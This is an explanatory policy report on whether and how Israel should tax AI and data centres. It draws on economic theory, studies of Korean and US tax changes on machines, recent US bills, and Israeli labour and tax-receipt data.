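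Korinek and Lockwood would shift the burden to consumption. A steady tax on spending reaches people who live on old wealth as well as people who live on wages, and it does not change the reward for saving. They sort the proposed AI taxes accordingly:

| Tax | What it falls on | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Equipment that companies can build more of | Mainly stage 2 |
| Robot tax | Equipment that companies can build more of | Mainly stage 2 |
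| Token tax, with businesses exempt | What people consume | Stage 1 |
| Tax on robot services to households | What people consume | Stage 1 |
| Tax on digital services to consumers | What people consume | Stage 1 |

In a shorter article, Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing compute now with taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. According to the article's disclosure, Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at Anthropic, an AI company, which had no say in the analysis.

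They allow an exception if evasion or administrative problems limit how much the state can raise by taxing consumption. A tax on capital may then do more good than harm. Israel's VAT is already 18%, and the ministry has failed to remove even the exemption for fruit and vegetables. The objection to taxing computing weakens as Israel gets closer to such limits.

In stage 2, which is hypothetical, AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest most of what they produce, so taxes on wages or spending would raise little. The state then has to tax the capital itself, and the difficulty is to raise enough for people to live on without stunting the capital's growth. In the simplest version of the model, the best annual rate depends only on how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later, and is about 4%. With a different but common assumption about how people spread their spending over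 time, it is about 11%. The ministry's advice concerns the short and medium term, which is stage 1, and on this account it would be wrong in stage 2.

A token tax with the business exemption shown in the table raises revenue from households but does nothing to slow automation. In Israel, VAT already has the same effect wherever the Tax Authority can collect it from foreign sellers.

*Position* (2026) argues for token taxes with a different aim. It treats them as a form of robot tax that would bring the tax on automated work closer to the tax on human work, which businesses also pay. The paper rates the risk to innovation as low for a token tax and high for a tax on the number of calculations a computer performs. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they show that even committed supporters of taxing AI have doubts about taxing raw computation.

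### Land, pollution and computing

Economists who oppose a compute tax often support taxes on land, because landowners can't respond by supplying less of it. Suppose a data center developer will pay up to a million shekels a year for an empty plot beside a power substation in the Negev. If the state charges 300,000 a year for the site, the developer offers the owner 700,000. The owner earns less, but the data center still gets built. If the state instead charges 300,000 for the servers, the developer may install fewer of them or build in another country.

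However, the charge has to depend on the empty site, because a charge that rises with the number of servers discourages servers just as a compute tax does. Korinek and Lockwood also warn against treating things as fixed when they only look fixed in the short run. Grid capacity is scarce in Israel today, but power companies can build more if data centers pay for it.

The case for taxing pollution is that it harms people other than the polluter. A pollution tax gives a data center that runs diesel generators next to a town a reason to change them. A compute tax charges that data center the same for an hour of processing as one running on solar power in the desert, so it has no reason to clean up. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this approach to AI more widely by identifying particular harms and considering a separate tax for each. The ministry's willingness to charge data centers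 for energy and land while rejecting a compute tax is therefore consistent with standard theory, provided the charges reflect costs and site values.

### A small country that buys its AI abroad

The estimates above come from the United States, a market large enough to affect the price of technology. Israel buys too little to do so, so Israelis, rather than foreign suppliers, would probably bear a tax on AI services from abroad.

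In a competitive market, buyers bear a share S / (S + D) of a tax, where S measures how strongly supply responds to the price and D how strongly demand does. If the whole world charged the tax, with S equal to 2 and D equal to 1, buyers would bear two thirds of it. If only Israel charged it, and Israelis bought 0.5% of the world's AI services, suppliers could sell to everyone else instead. The supply available to Israel would therefore respond far more strongly to the price, with an S of about 600, and Israeli buyers would bear 99.8% of the tax. For an AI service that costs 400 shekels before a 10% tax, the Israeli company would pay about 440 and the foreign supplier would still receive about 400.

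Who pays inside Israel depends on the company. A bank can pass much of the 40 shekels on to its customers if its competitors owe the same tax. A software exporter has to match foreign prices, so the money comes out of its profits or its wages. If its investors can move their money abroad, they will not accept lower profits for long, and its employees end up bearing much of the tax. A tax meant to protect workers from machines could therefore lower the pay of Israelis who work with them. Acemoglu and colleagues make the same point about capital in general, arguing that workers bear the whole burden of a tax on capital that can move with perfect ease.

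A tax on chips or processing time inside Israel would be even easier to escape, because companies can use computers abroad. Most of the computing would leave, and the state would collect little. Landowners and construction companies would lose business, while everyone else would go on using AI as before. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts tax havens and creative transfers within multinationals wherever countries tax AI without cooperating. A tax on buying AI services is harder to avoid, since the bank and its accounts are in Israel. But a multinational could still buy the AI through its parent company, leaving purely Israeli companies to pay the tax.

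All this strengthens the ministry's case against a compute tax, but it does not prove that the harm would far exceed the benefit. Suppose Israeli companies spend a billion shekels a year on AI and buy 10% less when a tax raises the price by 10%. The state collects 90 million shekels, while the companies lose about 95 million, including the value of the AI they no longer buy. The difference of 5 million is waste. At a rate of 20%, the state collects 160 million and the waste is 20 million, because waste grows roughly with the square of the rate. For a small tax to do far more harm than good, it would have to drive away companies or slow growth for years. Finding out whether taxes have such effects requires evidence from real tax changes.

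Buying from abroad also weakens the ministry's case in one respect. When an American company replaces a clerk with American AI, the US government can tax the supplier's profits and its engineers' wages, but when an Israeli company buys the same service, that tax revenue goes to another government. Israel recovers part of the loss because a country ultimately pays for its imports with exports, and the people who produce those exports earn taxable wages. But this takes time, and a bank clerk who loses their job may not be able to do the work exporters need.

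Costinot and Werning's framework covers imported AI because it treats imports at world prices as another technology that can replace workers. Dizikes reports that they estimate a tax of only 0.03% to 0.11% on trade with China. The rate is low because Americans spent much more on that trade than on robots, while its effect on wages was similar. Imported AI would justify a higher rate only if it widened wage gaps more, per shekel spent, than trade with China did.

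The strongest reason for Israel to tax foreign AI may be that the sellers do not face full competition. If a supplier has a monopoly and sets a separate price for Israel, it may absorb part of a tax rather than lose customers. In the textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and each additional unit costs the same to supply, the monopolist absorbs half. Of the 40 shekels in the example, 20 would come out of foreign profits that Israel cannot otherwise tax. A supplier that charges one price worldwide, or that has close competitors, would absorb little or nothing.

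Even a well-designed tax could slow automation only in work that Israelis do for other Israelis. It might keep a bank clerk employed for a few more years, but a Haifa translator who works for London publishers competes with AI that the publishers can buy themselves, at a price no Israeli tax affects.

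## What happened when governments taxed or subsidized machines and computing

Taxes on AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, so the best evidence comes from taxes on machines. After South Korea cut a tax credit for automation equipment in 2018, companies bought fewer robots, but on average they did not clearly hire more people. In the United States, the factories that gained most from faster tax write-offs bought more machines and hired more people. Neither result fits the idea that taxing machines saves jobs and subsidizing them destroys jobs.

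### South Korea's smaller credit for robots

Korea still subsidized robots after the change that the press called a "robot tax". Companies could subtract part of the price of automated equipment from their tax bills. Until 2017 this credit was 7% of the price for small companies, 5% for medium-sized companies and 3% for large ones. In 2018 it fell to 3% for medium-sized companies and 1% for large ones, and stayed at 7% for small ones. A medium-sized company that spent $100,000 on robots therefore paid $2,000 more in tax than before.

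The government took office in May 2017, after the president's impeachment, and rolled back tax breaks for large companies to reduce inequality. Its motives had little to do with robots, which makes the cut useful to researchers. If the government had acted because robot sales were booming, researchers could not have separated the effect of the cut from the effect of the boom ending.

In the Korean chapter of the dissertation *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, Braun (2026) and four colleagues measured the effect in three ways. Within Korea, each additional percentage point in an industry's share of affected companies meant 33 fewer new robots a year, about 4% of the earlier average. Compared with the same industries in Japan, Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots. Yearly investment as a share of total assets also fell by about 3 percentage points more at affected companies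 than at matched unaffected companies of similar size and age in the same industry.

These effects are surprisingly large for such a small change. In Braun's example, the cut raised the cost of $100,000 worth of robots, after tax savings, from about $75,500 to $77,500, or less than 3%. The average company in the sample invested about 6% of its assets a year, so a fall of 3 percentage points cuts investment by about half. Yet tax returns show that only about a quarter of large companies used the credit.

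Other causes probably contributed. The same government also cut the credits for safety equipment and research. If Korean carmakers had a few bad years and Japanese ones did not, that would also look like an effect of the tax. Braun considers the results broadly in line with earlier research, including a study in which investment fell by 17% to 20% after a government ended a generous write-off. The evidence that companies bought fewer robots is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how many fewer.

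The results for jobs are weaker. An earlier version of the study, by Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, reported that affected companies had increased employment. In the 2026 version the average increase is 2%, too small to distinguish from chance. Only the larger and older companies, which can usually borrow more easily, clearly increased employment, by about 4%. Their wage bills hardly rose, so most of the new employees were probably low-paid.

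Smaller and younger companies cut their investment by about 5% of their assets, and there was no clear evidence that they hired more workers instead. The credit had given them cash as well as a reason to buy robots, and they could not easily borrow to replace that cash. A tax meant to restrain large employers could therefore do the most damage to companies that are short of money.

Larger companies also increased their sales by about 6%. Braun infers that the old credit had led them to buy robots they did not need. That is possible, but their total investment hardly changed, so something else may have raised their sales.

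A separate study of the same reform, by Kang and colleagues (2024), also found that employment rose. According to Braun's summary, companies with yearly revenue of 50 to 200 billion won employed about 3.8% more people, while earnings per worker fell. In the economic models where a small robot tax is beneficial, the benefit comes from higher pay for routine workers. Neither Korean study found higher pay, although new low-paid employees could pull down the average and hide a raise for existing staff.

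### Faster write-offs in the United States

The United States has changed its tax treatment of machines in the opposite direction. A company normally deducts the cost of a machine from its taxable profit over several years. Under *bonus depreciation*, which began in the early 2000s, it can deduct an additional share in the first year. The total deduction stays the same but comes sooner, which saves the company roughly

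τ × b × (1 − z)

for each dollar it spends. Here τ is the tax rate, b is the share it can deduct at once, and z is what a dollar of ordinary deductions, spread over the years, is worth today. With a tax rate of 35%, a bonus of 50% and a z of 0.88, the company saves 2.1 cents per dollar. If ordinary rules already let it deduct the machine quickly, so that z is 0.95, it saves only 0.9 cents.

Economists use this difference to measure the effect of the tax break. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2019), in *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, compared counties where many people worked in industries that gain a lot from bonus depreciation with counties where few did. In New Jersey, for example, those industries employed 56% of workers in Atlantic County but 16% in Hunterdon County, 120 miles away.

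A county with high exposure to the tax break (at the 75th percentile) ended up, on average, with 2.1% more jobs and 1.9% higher total earnings than one with low exposure (at the 25th), so earnings per worker did not rise. The tax break cost the government between $20,000 and $50,000 per additional job. Buildings and intellectual property did not qualify for it, and the researchers found no similar job growth in industries that invest mainly in them.

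Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, used confidential census data on individual factories from 1997 to 2011 to compare the third that gained most from the tax break with the rest. The favored factories increased their investment by 15.8% relative to the others, and by 2011 they had 7.8% more capital and 9.5% more employees. Jobs for production workers, who work directly with machines, grew most, by 11.5%.

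Average earnings in these factories fell by 2.7% because the factories hired more young and less educated people, who tend to earn less. After adjusting for this, Curtis and colleagues found no significant change in pay. They also found no gain in productivity, although politicians usually promise that such tax breaks will raise both productivity and pay.

When machines get cheaper, a factory may replace some workers with them, but its costs also fall, so it may sell more and need more workers. Curtis and colleagues attribute 90% of the increase in demand for production workers to this growth in sales. They also estimate that machines and production workers complement each other, as when a new cutting machine needs someone to operate it.

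Curtis and colleagues conclude that bonus depreciation, an American tax break, did not reduce the demand for labor below its efficient level. This conclusion challenges the argument by Acemoglu and colleagues that such tax breaks encourage companies to replace too many workers.

However, Garrett and colleagues found that the favored counties gained no more jobs after 2005, even though the government revived the tax break in 2008 and companies responded by investing even more. In the industries most likely to lose jobs to automation, employment grew fastest at first and then fell fastest after 2006. The machines companies bought later may have needed fewer people.

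The type of machine may also explain why some Korean companies hired people when machines became more expensive, while American companies hired when machines became cheaper. The American tax break covered most equipment, and hotels and restaurants provided a third of the jobs in the industries that gained most. A restaurant that buys a second oven may need another cook. Korea's credit covered robots, automated warehouses and other equipment that runs largely by itself.

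Both American studies compare places or factories, so they cannot show how many jobs the whole country gained. If a favored factory in Ohio takes customers from one in Indiana, the jobs lost in Indiana make the gain in Ohio look larger, when a national total would subtract them.

### What the results mean for AI services

Newer research has mostly found that investment in technology adds jobs. *Integrators* (Bijnens, Humlum and Vanormelingen, 2026) cites several recent studies in which companies that invested employed more people without changing their mix of skills. One of these studies, by Hirvonen and colleagues, examined a Finnish subsidy for new technology. According to Braun, companies used the subsidy to make new kinds of products rather than to replace workers.

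Park and Shin (2025), in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity*, studied AI adoption in Korean companies. Companies that adopted AI employed more people and produced more per worker, but at first they added temporary rather than permanent jobs. Workers' share of income also fell. The study did not examine a tax, and companies that were already growing may have been more likely to buy AI. Still, it suggests that rising employment does not prove that a finance ministry's tax base is safe.

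Companies also buy AI agents differently from robots. An Israeli insurer that subscribes to an AI claims service deducts each bill at once, so z in the formula above is 1 and the saving is zero. The tax break in the American studies therefore does not help the insurer, although it does help the company that builds the data center behind the service. In Korea, too, the fall in investment came entirely from physical equipment, while investment in intangible assets, such as software, did not change significantly.

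A tax on subscriptions would probably work faster than Korea's cut, which affected only new purchases. A factory that already had 50 robots had no reason to scrap them, but the insurer pays for its AI every month and could cancel it as soon as a tax made it more expensive than a clerk. A tax could therefore affect jobs that companies had already automated.

A tax on AI would also strain small companies' finances less at the start than Korea's cut to its robot tax credit did. A robot can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars up front, so Korean companies with little cash suffered when the credit fell. A small accounting firm can start using AI for the price of a subscription, and a 5% tax would add 5% to each bill.

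Some Israeli businesses may find it harder to repeat the growth in sales that created jobs in American factories. A Haifa software exporter whose costs fall can look for more customers abroad. A bank that needs fewer clerks per account cannot open many more accounts in a country of ten million people. AI is therefore more likely to reduce employment at the bank, even if it works equally well in both companies.

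### Taxes on electricity, computing and tokens

Governments have so far found it easier to charge data centers than AI agents. Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax directly on data centers' electricity use, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. Most other US proposals have not advanced beyond bills or drafts. Leddy describes the main federal proposals as of August 2026 in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The table also includes an Ohio electricity tariff, which is not a tax but serves a similar purpose.

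| Measure | What it charges, and how much | Who pays | Possible ways around it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas bill | Electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity | Many small sites, or sites abroad | Bill, August 2026 |
| Casar bill | Tokens, at a rate that depends on unemployment | Companies that sell or use AI | AI that a company runs on its own servers | Bill, August 2026 |
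| Wyden draft | A percentage of data centers' total receipts | Operators of US data centers | Data centers abroad | Draft for comment, August 2026 |
| Warner bill | No new tax, but an end to bonus depreciation for data centers | Companies that control AI data centers | Data centers abroad | Bill, July 2026 |
| Sanders bill | A one-time tax on large AI companies, in stock | The companies, and so their shareholders | Moving the parent company abroad in time | Bill, June 2026 |
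| Ohio tariff | At least 85% of the grid capacity a data center reserves, for up to 12 years, even if it uses less | Large data centers | Reserving less, or generating power on site | In force |

Electricity is easy to tax because utilities already measure it, but determining how much of it AI uses is much harder. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, by Faivre and Cen, gives the example of a search engine whose results indirectly supply data for training AI models. Salinas's bill avoids this problem by taxing all the electricity large data centers use, including for non-AI tasks such as storing family photos.

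The rate in that bill is low. A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock would owe about $8.8 million a year, although it may have cost billions to build. Representative Andrea Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year nationwide. CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has also proposed an excise tax on data centers' energy.

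Critics worry more about where companies will build. The Tax Foundation, a research group, warned that ending bonus depreciation for American data centers could drive investment overseas, Leddy reports. The formula above suggests the effect would be modest. At the current US tax rate of 21% and a z of 0.9, ending full first-year write-offs would cost a company 2.1 cents per dollar of equipment. Even Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a critic of restrictions on data centers, thinks companies would build them without subsidies.

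A token tax is different because the seller can charge it where the customer is, so *Position* favors taxing AI at the point of sale. But a business could download a free model and run it on its own servers, leaving no sale to tax.

Governments would also have to decide what to count. "What counts as one robot?" the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asked in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), and he had similar doubts about tokens. AI companies already count tokens for billing, but each model divides text differently. If each token were taxed, a supplier could redesign its model to use fewer, longer tokens for the same work.

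Hebrew makes this worse because it still needs more tokens than English to express the same idea, as Hadas Lorber and Ido Ben David (2026) note in *כלכלת הטוקנים* ("The token economy"). An Israeli company would therefore pay more tax for a contract in Hebrew than for an English translation of it. Ben David works for Nebius, which sells computing for AI, but this point does not depend on that interest.

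The price of a token is also falling. A tax of 1 shekel per million tokens adds 5% to the price when a million tokens cost 20 shekels and 50% when they cost 2. A tax set as a percentage of the bill would avoid both this problem and the one with Hebrew. It would resemble value-added tax, except that businesses could not reclaim it.

Representative Greg Casar's bill addresses one of the Israeli ministry's concerns, uncertainty about how AI will affect jobs, because a government would not have to decide now which forecast to believe. The tax would start low and rise if AI caused mass unemployment, according to an interview on TaxProf Blog. The revenue would pay for jobs in fields such as childcare and construction.

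But unemployment also rises for reasons unrelated to AI. In a recession, or after a war, the tax would go up just as companies were struggling to survive. A better trigger might be a fall in employment in the occupations that use AI most, although companies and officials would argue about which occupations to include.

A tax that slows AI also raises less money, as the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out. Suppose companies spend a billion shekels on AI and the government adds a 10% tax. If they cut their purchases by 5%, it collects 95 million and has hardly slowed automation. If they cut them by 60%, it collects only 40 million. Supporters who promise both new revenue and many saved jobs have to explain how much they expect companies to cut their purchases.

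Korea is debating such taxes again, despite its experience with the robot credit. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2025) opposed taxes on robots and tokens, arguing that the savings from automation raise wages and profits and lower prices, and that the extra demand creates other jobs. It recommended restoring Korea's investment tax credit to 10%, but Braun's results give some reason for caution, since a generous credit may have led larger companies to buy robots they did not need.

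### The debate at the IMF meetings

Two weeks after Abramzon's team delivered its paper, a panel at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank discussed whether governments should put special taxes on computing, energy or AI subscriptions, according to the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026). The panel also discussed where to tax the profits of large technology companies and whether to tax labor or capital more heavily. A tax that slowed the replacement of workers could protect some jobs, but it would delay gains in productivity and wages.

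Adrian Brown, head of the Windfall Trust, which studies the fiscal effects of AI, shared the Israeli ministry's worries about losing taxes on wages and on profits that go abroad. Brown also warned that if AI makes some services free or very cheap, there is less spending to tax, a danger that does not appear in the press accounts of the Israeli paper. For instance, a family that replaces a 200-shekel tutoring lesson with a free chatbot no longer pays value-added tax on the lesson.

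Brown's group estimated that if AI displaced 30% of workers in rich countries over ten years, government revenue would fall by 3% to 4%, or by about 8% if income also moved abroad. More than half of the larger loss would come from income leaving the country, which matters a great deal to a country that imports most of its AI. The group assumed the 30% displacement rather than predicting it, and Brown was a guest on the panel, so the estimate does not represent the IMF's position.

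### Israel's plan for a levy on data centers

In June 2026, NEWSru.co.il, citing the business daily TheMarker, reported that Finance Ministry officials intended to examine the costs that data centers impose on everyone else, and possibly a special tax to cover them. The officials worried that data centers would deplete Israel's natural gas faster and raise electricity prices. They also considered requiring developers to build power plants next to their data centers.

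Developers had requested connections for data centers totaling 6 gigawatts, nearly a third of Israel's peak consumption. The report equates this with 1.2 million households. That is 5 kilowatts per household, about what a home draws with the oven and the air conditioning on. If all these data centers ran at full capacity all year, they would use about 53 billion kilowatt-hours, or 30% of the consumption implied by Salinas's revenue estimate for the whole United States.

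This comparison suggests that many of the projects will never be built. A developer unsure of getting a connection may apply in several places, since an application costs much less than a data center. The ministry therefore has to plan without knowing whether electricity demand could be enormous or quite ordinary.

Ohio's tariff addresses this uncertainty. A data center that reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 40 still has to pay for 85. This gives developers a reason to request only what they expect to need, and it keeps households from paying for power lines that nobody uses. An Israeli tax on electricity consumption would not have this effect, because a data center that never opened would not pay it.

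The ministry's concern about electricity prices is a reasonable basis for a levy. Suppose existing customers use 100 units of electricity that cost 50 agorot each, and data centers need 30 more from new plants at 60 agorot each. If everyone pays the average cost, the price rises to about 52 agorot. Households then pay more, while data centers pay less than their electricity costs to produce. If data centers paid a levy of 10 agorot per unit, they would cover the full 60 and households would still pay 50.

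The concern about gas is a weaker argument for charging only data centers. A desalination plant depletes the gas fields just as much as a data center does for each kilowatt-hour it uses from a gas-fired power station. If gas is too cheap because its price does not reflect future shortages, a charge on all gas would solve the problem better. A levy on data centers alone for this purpose would be much closer to the compute tax that Abramzon's team rejected in September.

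Requiring developers to build their own power plants would spare other customers the cost of new plants, but if the developers burned gas, the gas fields would empty just as quickly. They could use solar power instead, but they would need a lot of land and some way to keep the computers running at night.

By September the idea was still not settled policy, and Abramzon's paper suggested only that the government consider such charges. The June plan is consistent with the paper's advice against taxing AI if the levy covers the cost of new power plants and grid connections, but not if the ministry uses data centers to raise general revenue or charges them for gas that other customers can burn without paying the same charge.

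The levy could also conflict with another government goal. In June the government adopted Decision 4255, which Lorber and Ben David describe as a plan to secure, within five years, access to computing equivalent to about 100,000 AI accelerators (the specialized chips that run AI models). If each accelerator draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, they need 200 megawatts in total, about a thirtieth of the power developers requested. The government could therefore reject most of the projects and still reach its goal.

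A moderate levy would hardly affect the cost of the remaining computing. At the 1 cent per kilowatt-hour in Salinas's bill, the levy on an accelerator running all year would be about $175, and the chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A levy several times as high might persuade some developers to build elsewhere, but Israel would then need fewer new power plants.

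## What Israeli data show about jobs, profits and tax receipts

By November 2026, the losses that Abramzon's team warned of had not appeared in Israel's tax receipts. The state collected about 509 billion shekels in tax in 2025 and expects about 567 billion in 2026. High-tech employment has hardly changed, despite a wave of layoffs. But software companies are laying off far more of their staff than hardware companies, and some of the new revenue depends on one company, the chip designer Nvidia.

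### Which jobs AI could help or replace

In July 2026 the IMF published an estimate of how many Israeli workers AI could help and how many it could replace. The paper, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Israel's Labor Market* (Emeksiz 2026), gives each occupation two scores. The first, *exposure*, measures how much of the job AI can do. It is based on an American database of the abilities each occupation needs, which are matched with things AI can do, such as recognizing images or generating text. An ability counts for more if it is important and complex in that job.

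The second score, *complementarity*, measures whether AI is more likely to help workers than to replace them. It depends partly on how much responsibility workers have, how serious their mistakes are, how routine the work is and how much training it takes. AI can read an X-ray and write an advertisement, but a hospital still wants a doctor to take responsibility for the diagnosis, so a doctor scores higher than a copywriter.

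Emeksiz combined these scores with Israel's 2023 labor force survey and split each score into high and low at its median.

| Group | High exposure, AI likely to help | High exposure, AI could replace | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 44.1% | 23.1% | 32.8% |
| Private sector | 34.6% | 30.8% | 34.5% |
| Public sector | 66.7% | 7.6% | 25.7% |
| Women | 50.6% | 24.0% | 25.4% |
| Men | 37.7% | 22.1% | 40.2% |
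| Under 30 | 31.7% | 28.7% | 39.6% |
| Over 45 | 46.7% | 18.7% | 34.6% |
| College or university education | 66.4% | 25.3% | 8.3% |
| Non-Haredi Jews | 48.2% | 25.8% | 25.9% |
| Haredi Jews | 55.1% | 20.5% | 24.3% |
| Arab Israelis | 27.5% | 14.9% | 57.7% |

The occupations most at risk include sales workers, computing specialists, and business and administration professionals. Public employees are much safer because so many work in education and health care.

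This pattern is bad for the treasury. When the state taxes a teacher's salary, it gets back some of its own money, whereas taxes on private-sector wages bring in new money. AI could replace nearly a third of private-sector workers. Many of the people at risk in computing and finance also earn enough to pay a lot of income tax.

The percentages are not forecasts of job losses, because the method uses the median as its dividing line and so only ranks occupations against one another. If AI became twice as good at everything, neither the ranking nor the percentages would change. The categories are also broad, with only 36 occupations for the whole economy. For example, business and administration professionals are at risk, while the "associate professionals" who do technical work in accounting and human resources are among those AI will probably help, even though the two groups may work in the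 same office and use the same software.

A high score also does not mean that an employer will buy AI or that AI will cost less than the worker. In a 2025 survey that Emeksiz cites, about 28% of Israeli firms reported using AI. The share was 83% in information and communications but 12% in hotels and restaurants. Emeksiz did not measure whether employment had changed in the occupations at risk.

### What AI could do to pay

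Economists at the Taub Center, an Israeli social policy institute, estimated the effect on wages. Debowy, Epstein and Weiss (2026), in *The Expected Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Wage Gaps in Israel*, applied a method that Daron Acemoglu had used for the United States. They first multiplied three numbers:

0.24 × 0.23 × 0.17 ≈ 0.009

Workers in occupations that AI could largely take over earn 24% of all wages. Debowy and colleagues assume that employers will find it worthwhile to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, and that production costs will fall by 17% wherever they use it. Under these assumptions, productivity rises by 0.9%. Companies also invest more because their equipment has become more productive, and average pay is 1.55% higher after ten years. By comparison, real wages rose by an average of 2.7% a year between 2014 and 2024.

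On these assumptions, AI would slightly enlarge the base of taxed wages. But the 23% comes from a study of computer vision, a much narrower technology than today's AI agents. If employers used AI for 60% of the exposed work and saved 35% each time, productivity would rise by about 5% instead of 0.9%. Debowy and colleagues expect a larger overall effect to change wage gaps in the same directions, but by more.

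Even in the cautious scenario, 29% to 30% of workers belong to groups whose average pay would fall. The pay advantage of a bachelor's degree would shrink by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. That would reduce tax revenue somewhat, because high salaries are taxed at higher rates. The pay gap between Jews and Arabs, which was 45%, would narrow by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, partly because fewer Arab Israelis do the office work that this kind of AI can take over.

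Emeksiz expects women to benefit more from AI than men, while Debowy and colleagues expect the 23% hourly gender pay gap to widen by half a percentage point to one point. They differ because Emeksiz allows for AI helping people do their jobs, such as by helping a teacher prepare lessons. Debowy and colleagues count only the work that AI takes over, and they leave out new kinds of work it creates. Neither study can settle the question, because both are projections from data collected before most employers had started using AI.

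### Many layoffs, but almost as many jobs

In 2024 high-tech employed about one in nine Israeli workers but produced about a sixth of the country's output and more than half of its exports. Its share of income tax is also far larger than its share of jobs, because tax rates rise with pay. An employee who earns 12,000 shekels a month pays roughly 1,000 in income tax, and one who earns 35,000 pays roughly 8,000. If every high-tech employee earned the higher salary and everyone else the lower one, high-tech would pay half of all income tax on wages. The real share is smaller, because some people in other fields, such as doctors and bankers, are also well paid, and some high-tech employees earn less than engineers do.

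The Israel Innovation Authority and the consulting firm Zviran surveyed high-tech employers about the first half of 2026. Globes reported in August that the number of employees had hardly changed, despite layoffs. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Dramatic split*, those layoffs amounted to 6.6% of staff at software companies and 1.1% at hardware companies.

AI may be contributing to both figures. It can write software, so software companies may need fewer programmers. It also needs chips and computing infrastructure, and the Israeli companies that design them are expanding. The survey found that AI was already affecting recruitment but did not explain most of the layoffs. If one part of the industry hires about as many people as another lets go, tax receipts may change little.

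In The Jerusalem Post's *Some 9,500 employees laid off from Israeli hi-tech firms*, the career consultant Hayut Yogev estimates that about 9,500 people were laid off in the first half of the year and expects 65% of them to look for another high-tech job. Globes' *Layoffs mounting up* (2026) reports nearly 2,000 more layoffs between the start of October and mid-November, and lists AI and the removal of management layers among the reasons. These figures average about 1,600 layoffs a month in the first half of the year and 1,300 a month in the autumn, so layoffs were not speeding up if the two counts are comparable.

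People who lose these jobs seem to have trouble finding new ones. According to Globes' *Sharp rise in tech sector job seekers* (2026), the number of job seekers with five to eight years of experience in high-tech has risen by 138% since 2023. That percentage can sound worse than it is because it doesn't show how many people are looking for work. A rise from 1,000 people to 2,380, for example, would be 138%.

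Press reports conflict on what the government's Employment Service thinks is the cause. Globes reported in July that the service insisted AI was not to blame. The same month, The Jerusalem Post's *Severe report* said the service linked a record number of unemployed tech workers to AI, and the newspaper's *Head of employment service* attributed the same view to the service's director general, Inbal Mashash.

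Other experts in *Severe report* blame high interest rates, a weak dollar and overhiring. The dollar alone could explain many layoffs. At 3.70 shekels to the dollar, a salary of 35,000 shekels costs an American parent company about $9,500 a month. At about 3.01, the rate in September 2026, the same salary costs about $11,600, 23% more. A manager in California who has to cut costs might then lay off engineers in Haifa, whether or not AI can do their work.

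Employers' explanations also leave it unclear whether AI is causing the layoffs. Ela Levi-Weinrib (2026) reported in June, in *5%-10% בהייטק עלולים למצוא עצמם בלי עבודה השנה* ("5%–10% in high-tech could find themselves out of work this year"), that most companies gave AI as the official reason for their layoffs, but that some people in the industry considered it an excuse. Investors would probably rather hear that a company is replacing staff with AI than that it hired too many people in 2021.

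Whatever their cause, layoffs on this scale would barely reduce the state's tax receipts. Suppose all 9,500 people earned 35,000 shekels a month and none of them found work for a year. The state would lose about 8,000 shekels a month in income tax from each person, or about 900 million shekels in total. That is less than 0.2% of what it expects to collect in 2026. Rising receipts therefore don't rule out job losses from AI.

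### Nvidia's profits and the labor share

Nvidia has so far brought profits into Israel, whereas Abramzon's team feared that AI would move high-tech profits out. The company develops products in Israel and has them manufactured abroad. Because its Israeli business is registered locally, the sales count as Israeli exports even though the goods never enter the country. For years, exports of this kind came to about $2 billion a quarter. In the first quarter of 2026 they reached $8 billion, according to Globes' *Israel's fiscal deficit narrows, thanks to Nvidia* (2026), and the market and the government attribute them mainly to Nvidia.

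Jonathan Katz, chief economist at Leader Capital Markets, estimates that Nvidia pays 7.5% tax on these exports after costs, or about 2.5 billion shekels a quarter. To pay as much tax, a cost-plus R&D center with a 10% markup and the ordinary 23% company tax rate would have to spend about 435 billion shekels a year, nearly a fifth of Israel's GDP. The comparison shows why the ministry wants companies to own their intellectual property in Israel.

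Nvidia accounts for less of the rise in tax revenue than the Globes headline suggests. Katz's estimate of Nvidia's tax payments comes to 7.5 billion shekels over nine months, while the state's tax revenue rose by 52 billion. Even if Nvidia had paid nothing the year before, its payments would make up only about a seventh of the increase. The estimate leaves out the tax that Nvidia's employees pay on their salaries and shares, which may be substantial, but most of the increase must have come from elsewhere.

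Nvidia's effect on economic growth is larger. Israel's economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, and without Nvidia it would have grown by 2.1%. Between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026 it grew by 10%, and Nvidia and similar companies contributed about a third of that growth. Katz expects Nvidia to keep paying a lot of tax in the coming quarters but is unsure about later years. In November, Zagrizak reported that Finance Ministry officials were also warning against relying on Nvidia's exceptional figures.

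Profits like these make the labor share harder to use as a warning sign. The Taub Center's calculation gives a rough idea of that share before AI spread. Debowy and colleagues treat a 27% saving on labor costs as 17% of the value a business adds, which implies that labor costs were about 63% of that value in Israel. The same calculation gives 57% for the United States, so Israel has more to lose if income moves from workers to owners.

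But the labor share can also fall because owners earn more, without workers earning less. Katz's figures imply that these exports bring in about 33 billion shekels a quarter after costs, or some 6% of Israel's output. Suppose the rest of the economy earns 100 shekels, of which workers receive 60, and Nvidia adds 6 shekels of profit. The labor share then falls from 60% to about 57%, although nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. The state also collects nearly half a shekel more in tax.

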